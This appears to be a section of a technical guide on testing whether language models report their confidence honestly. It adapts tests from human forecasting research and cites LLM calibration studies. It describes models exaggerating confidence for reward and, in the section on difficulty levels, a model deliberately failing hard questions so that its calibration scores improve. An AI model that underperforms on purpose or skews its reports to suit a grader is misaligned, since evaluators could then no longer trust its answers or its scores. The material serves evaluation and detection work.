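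### Check whether the reports predict the errors

If a model reports its beliefs, its reports don't predict their own errors. Ottaviani and Sørensen use this property as a test. In their statistical model, which assumes normal distributions, an honest forecast is uncorrelated with its error (the forecast minus the outcome). In a contest, high forecasts tend to be too high and low ones too low, so the correlation is positive. If forecasters shade their forecasts toward the public mean, the correlation is negative.

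For stated confidence, the designer can fit a straight line that predicts the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one) from the report. Honest reports give a line with a slope of 1 that passes through zero. Suppose a model's belief is 30% for half of its answers and 70% for the other half, but it reports 10% and 90%. The reports differ by 80 points and the shares of right answers by only 40, so the slope is 0.5. A slope below 1 indicates exaggeration. If the model reported 40% and 60% instead, the slope would be 2. A slope above 1 indicates shading toward the base rate.

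The height of the line matters too, because a grader's bonus for confidence can raise every report by the same amount. If the reports in the example were 40% and 80%, the line would have a slope of exactly 1 but would be ten points too low.

The test needs more questions when the reports vary less. With honest reports of 30% and 70%, about 525 independent questions give the slope a standard error of 0.1. If the reports have a standard deviation of only five percentage points, reaching the same standard error takes about 8,400 questions.

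### What the test found in human forecasters

Most studies that apply this test to people find exaggeration. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit Zitzewitz, and separately Bernhardt and Kutsoati, with versions of the test that account for public information and for errors that forecasters share. The results are clear evidence that analysts exaggerate when they forecast company earnings.

Marinovic and colleagues examined 1,318 forecasts of US economic growth that *Business Week* published between 1972 and 2004. The correlation between forecast and error was 0.41, and their figures imply a slope of about 0.5, as in the example above. They estimate that forecasters gave their private signals a weight of 0.27 when the right weight was 0.13.

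These forecasts are weaker evidence than the same number of independent forecasts would be, because they cover only 33 years, and an unexpected recession makes most forecasts for that year wrong. Ten responses from a language model to each of 100 questions have the same problem, so the designer should estimate uncertainty by resampling whole questions instead of single responses.

In 2006, Bernhardt, Campello and Kutsoati proposed another test, which counts how often forecasts above the consensus also exceed the outcome, and how often forecasts below the consensus also fall below the outcome. Honest forecasts should overshoot in either direction half the time. Allayioti and Garratt, in *Herding in the foreign exchange market*, applied this test to forecasts of nine currencies against the dollar up to 2024. About 77% of forecasters overshot more than half the time, which suggests exaggeration.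 But a test based on forecast revisions suggested herding in nearly nine out of ten cases. With an older consensus, it suggested herding in fewer than half.

The overshooting test doesn't suit yes-or-no outcomes. An honest 70% forecast exceeds the outcome only when the event doesn't happen, which is 30% of the time, so the test would wrongly suggest herding. The straight-line test avoids this problem.

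Models don't necessarily exaggerate their confidence just because people do. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on an AI forecasting system, found that pushing the system's forecasts toward 0 or 1 made them more accurate, which suggests a slope above 1. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a similar correction that turns 70% into 81%, but the average Brier penalty rose from 0.152 to 0.154.

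Averaging can also make honest forecasts look shaded, because the average gives too much weight to the information they share. Suppose two forecasters start from 50%, and each has independent evidence that is right 80% of the time. If both report 80%, the average is 80%, but their combined evidence supports 94%. The designer should therefore run the test on individual responses.

### Measure the information that the reports lose

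A model that reports the base rate as its confidence in every answer passes the first test, although its reports cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. Marinovic and colleagues also cite Foster and Vohra's proof that a forecaster who knows nothing can become almost perfectly calibrated over a long series of forecasts by randomizing them in the right way.

To detect this loss, the designer can split the average Brier penalty into three parts:

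Brier penalty = calibration term + uncertainty − resolution

The calibration term is the average squared gap between each stated confidence and the share of right answers at that confidence. Resolution is the average squared gap between those shares and the model's overall accuracy, y. Uncertainty is y(1 − y), so it depends only on accuracy. In the example with beliefs of 30% and 70%, y is 50% and uncertainty is 0.25.

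| Reports for beliefs of 30% and 70% | Slope | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% and 70% (honest) | 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 10% and 90% (exaggerated) | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| 40% and 60% (shaded) | 2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 40% and 80% (raised by ten points) | 1 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| 50% and 50% (base rate) | None | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The exaggerated reports and the base-rate reports have the same Brier penalty but need different fixes. A program could correct the exaggerated reports by changing 10% to 30% and 90% to 70%, but if two answers are both reported at 50%, it could not tell which is more likely to be correct.

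*Measurement Validity* applied this decomposition to 842 questions with every confidence signal, which avoids the mismatch in its pooled figures. Verbal confidence, recalibrated on other questions, had a lower calibration error (ECE) than agreement among ten samples (0.037 compared with 0.070). But agreement had a lower Brier penalty (0.147 compared with 0.171) because its resolution was twice as high. Verbal confidence stayed close to the base rate of 28%, and in nine of the ten combinations of model and dataset it never went above 50%. All the models were small, with at most 7 billion parameters.

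The designer should also count how often the model uses each confidence level. In the same study, five models reported their confidence as a number from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of their 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. If the trained model uses fewer levels than it did before training, the reward or the algorithm may have removed useful distinctions.

Small samples make calibration look worse than it is. If a perfectly calibrated model spreads its reports evenly over ten bins, its ECE will by chance be about 0.10 on 100 answers and 0.03 on 1,000. So two models' ECEs are comparable only if they come from similar numbers of answers.

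A low ECE can also hide opposite biases. Suppose a model reports 70% confidence in every answer and gets 90% of mathematics questions and 50% of history questions right. With equal numbers of each, its ECE is 0, although its confidence is 20 points too low in mathematics and 20 points too high in history. Calculating the error separately for each subject and type of question reveals both biases.

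Grouping answers by whether they were right is a mistake, because it makes even perfectly calibrated confidence look distorted. A calibrated report of 70% is always 30 points too low for right answers and 70 points too high for wrong ones. Honest forecasts vary less than outcomes because forecasters don't know everything. Ottaviani and Sørensen describe a similar error in the popular press, which takes this smaller variation as evidence of herding.

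### Separate incentive from inability

A model that makes predictable errors may exaggerate because exaggeration earned more reward, or because it overrates its own information. We can't tell which from the errors alone. Marinovic and colleagues likewise could not rule out that human forecasters overrate their own information.

One way to separate the two is to supply the probability. A prompt can describe a bag with seven red balls and three blue ones, then ask the model to predict the color of the next draw and state its confidence. The honest reply is "red, 70%". Any other confidence is a reporting error or a mistake in simple arithmetic, which the designer can detect without a draw. A few dozen such questions with different numbers of balls show how the model converts probabilities into reports. A model might copy an easy number but distort harder ones, so some questions should require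 it to estimate the probability from a few past draws.

Another test is to **ask the same questions with and without the incentive**. The cleanest comparison uses two models trained from the same starting point, one of them without the suspect part of the reward. Varying the prompt instead takes less compute. Arghal and colleagues did this and found that a strategic incentive made reports less informative. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) changes only the stated penalty for a wrong answer. A higher penalty should make a model abstain more often, but it should not change the model's confidence in a given answer, because the penalty doesn't affect whether the answer is right.

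If a prompt gives the model a role, the designer can ask the model again, outside that role, how confident it is in its answer. If its confidence drops, part of the confidence it first reported came from playing the role. *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) uses this method on answers that models wrote under instructions to be persuasive or to state falsehoods.

In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) gave six open-weight models questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. They presented each of the four options as either the model's own answer or the user's, changing nothing else, and asked the model how likely the option was to be correct. The table shows how much higher the models' estimates were when the answer appeared to be their own.

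| How the researchers measured confidence | Average confidence, six models | ECE, six models | Average confidence, GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to "true" | +15.8 points | +9.8 points | +7.6 points |
| Percentage that the model states | +18.1 points | +17.9 points | +11.2 points |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | +26.8 points | +26.1 points | +22.2 points |

The question and answer were identical in both conditions, so a lack of knowledge cannot explain the difference in confidence. But the experiment does not link the difference to a particular reward, and the lower figure is not necessarily the model's belief. Confidence in the four options should add up to 100%, but the average totals ranged from 198% to 315% when the answers appeared to be the model's own and from 135% to 243% when they appeared to be the user's. The researchers also supplied every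 option, so the model would not have chosen many of its "own" answers. The comparison is most useful when made both before and after training, since a gap that grows must come from something in the training.

The designer can also **compare reports with other signs of confidence**, such as agreement between samples, internal activity or the model's decisions. Kumaran and colleagues provide the best evidence that an internal confidence signal affects decisions. Their experiment had four phases:

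1. The models answered questions without an option to abstain, and the researchers measured their confidence.
2. The models saw the same questions with an option to abstain. The probability that GPT-4o had given its first answer predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the difficulty of the question did. At 77% confidence, it was equally likely to answer or abstain.
3. The researchers altered the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google, to resemble its activity when confidence was high or low. Abstention was 66.5% with the strongest push toward low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push toward high confidence.
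4. The prompt told the models to abstain below a given confidence. GPT-4o was overcautious. When its confidence was 80%, it was already as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of 46%.

The third phase shows that the signal causes abstention. But it would be wrong to treat any one signal as the model's belief, because the verbal rating and the answer probability had a correlation of only 0.3 to 0.4, and each helped predict abstention even after controlling for the other. The answer probabilities also needed recalibration on a separate set of 1,000 questions. Gemma's internal activity only weakly predicted whether an answer was right (AUROC 0.59), so it cannot replace an answer key.

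A model's decisions can show that its reported confidence is distorted, even without access to its internal activity. *Measurement Validity* gave models 1 point for a right answer, −2 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer, so answering raises the expected score if the chance of being right is above 67%. Yet the models declined to answer 26.8% of the questions for which they had stated at least 90% confidence.

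*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) presents a more general test. Models were asked for the probability of a medical diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. If the stated probability reflects all the information the model has about the diagnosis, the decision should not help predict who has the disease among patients given the same probability. Suppose a model states 60% for a group of patients and recommends treatment for some of them. If 70% of the patients recommended for treatment have the disease, compared with 40% of the others, the model's decisions contain information that its stated probabilities omit.

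Yamin and colleagues found such omissions, though they were small for the strongest models. A model that reports and decides at random also passes the test, so passing does not prove honesty. Yamin and colleagues therefore also check that a model's decisions change with the probability it states.

| Comparison | Result if the model lacks the information | Result if the reward distorts the report |
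|---|---|---|
| Supply the probability | The report matches it | The report departs from it |
| Remove the incentive | The report stays the same | The report changes |
| Use samples, internal activity or decisions | They add little to the report | They predict errors that the report misses |

A result in the last column of the third row may also occur because the model never learned to express its information as a number. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) found that asking a model to reflect its internal probabilities is not enough to make its stated confidence follow them. The designer should run the same comparison on the model from before training to see whether the gap was already there.

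### Compare accuracy at each level of difficulty

None of these measures of confidence reliably detects deliberate failure, and failing deliberately can even improve a model's scores on them. Suppose half the questions are easy, with a 90% chance of a right answer, and half are hard, with a 30% chance. One model attempts them all and reports its confidence honestly. Another does the same on the easy questions but answers "Unknown, 0%" on the hard ones.

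| Measure | Attempts every question | Gives up on hard questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 45% |
| ECE | 0 | 0 |
| AUROC | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Brier penalty | 0.15 | 0.045 |

Evaluators can find the missing right answers only by comparing the trained model with the right-or-wrong baseline at each level of difficulty. They can sort the questions by how often the starting model answers each one correctly over several samples. With about 290 questions at a given level, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting a fall in accuracy from 30% to 20%.

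Near-zero confidence on questions the model no longer answers correctly is a stronger sign of deliberate failure than lower accuracy alone, because flawed rewards can also lower accuracy by damaging reasoning. The designer can then tell the model to attempt every question. If accuracy on the hard questions recovers, the model could still answer them but had stopped doing so.

### Change the subject and the apparent grader

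A model can pass a calibration test on familiar questions by learning how often it is right on them. If it got 60% of its training questions right, always reporting 60% confidence gives an ECE of 0 on similar questions, but 0.30 on a subject where it gets 30% right. The new questions should include subjects where the model does much better or much worse than in training.

Other distortions vary by subject. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used verbal phrases to measure confidence, models were 26.8 points more confident in their own answers on MMLU, but only 13.5 points on school mathematics problems and 10.9 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions.

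The designer can test whether a model's confidence depends on the grader by keeping the questions and answers fixed and changing only who appears to be judging them. One prompt might mention a program with an answer key, another an expert who will rate the model's knowledge, and a third a customer who pays only for answers they accept. If the changes in confidence have a standard deviation of 20 points, asking 400 questions under each description estimates the average change with a standard error of one point. Finding no change is only weak evidence that the grader doesn't matter, because a short description may not affect a model that learned about its grader during training. A stronger test is to fine-tune copies of the model on documents about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did.

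Changes in wording that shouldn't matter can also alter the confidence a model reports. *Measurement Validity* asked for confidence as a number, as one of five labels and as a choice between answering and passing. The pairwise correlations were 0.13, −0.07 and 0.25. The test designer therefore needs several paraphrases of each description of the grader. A change in confidence counts as a response to the grader only if it is clearly larger than the differences between paraphrases of the same description.
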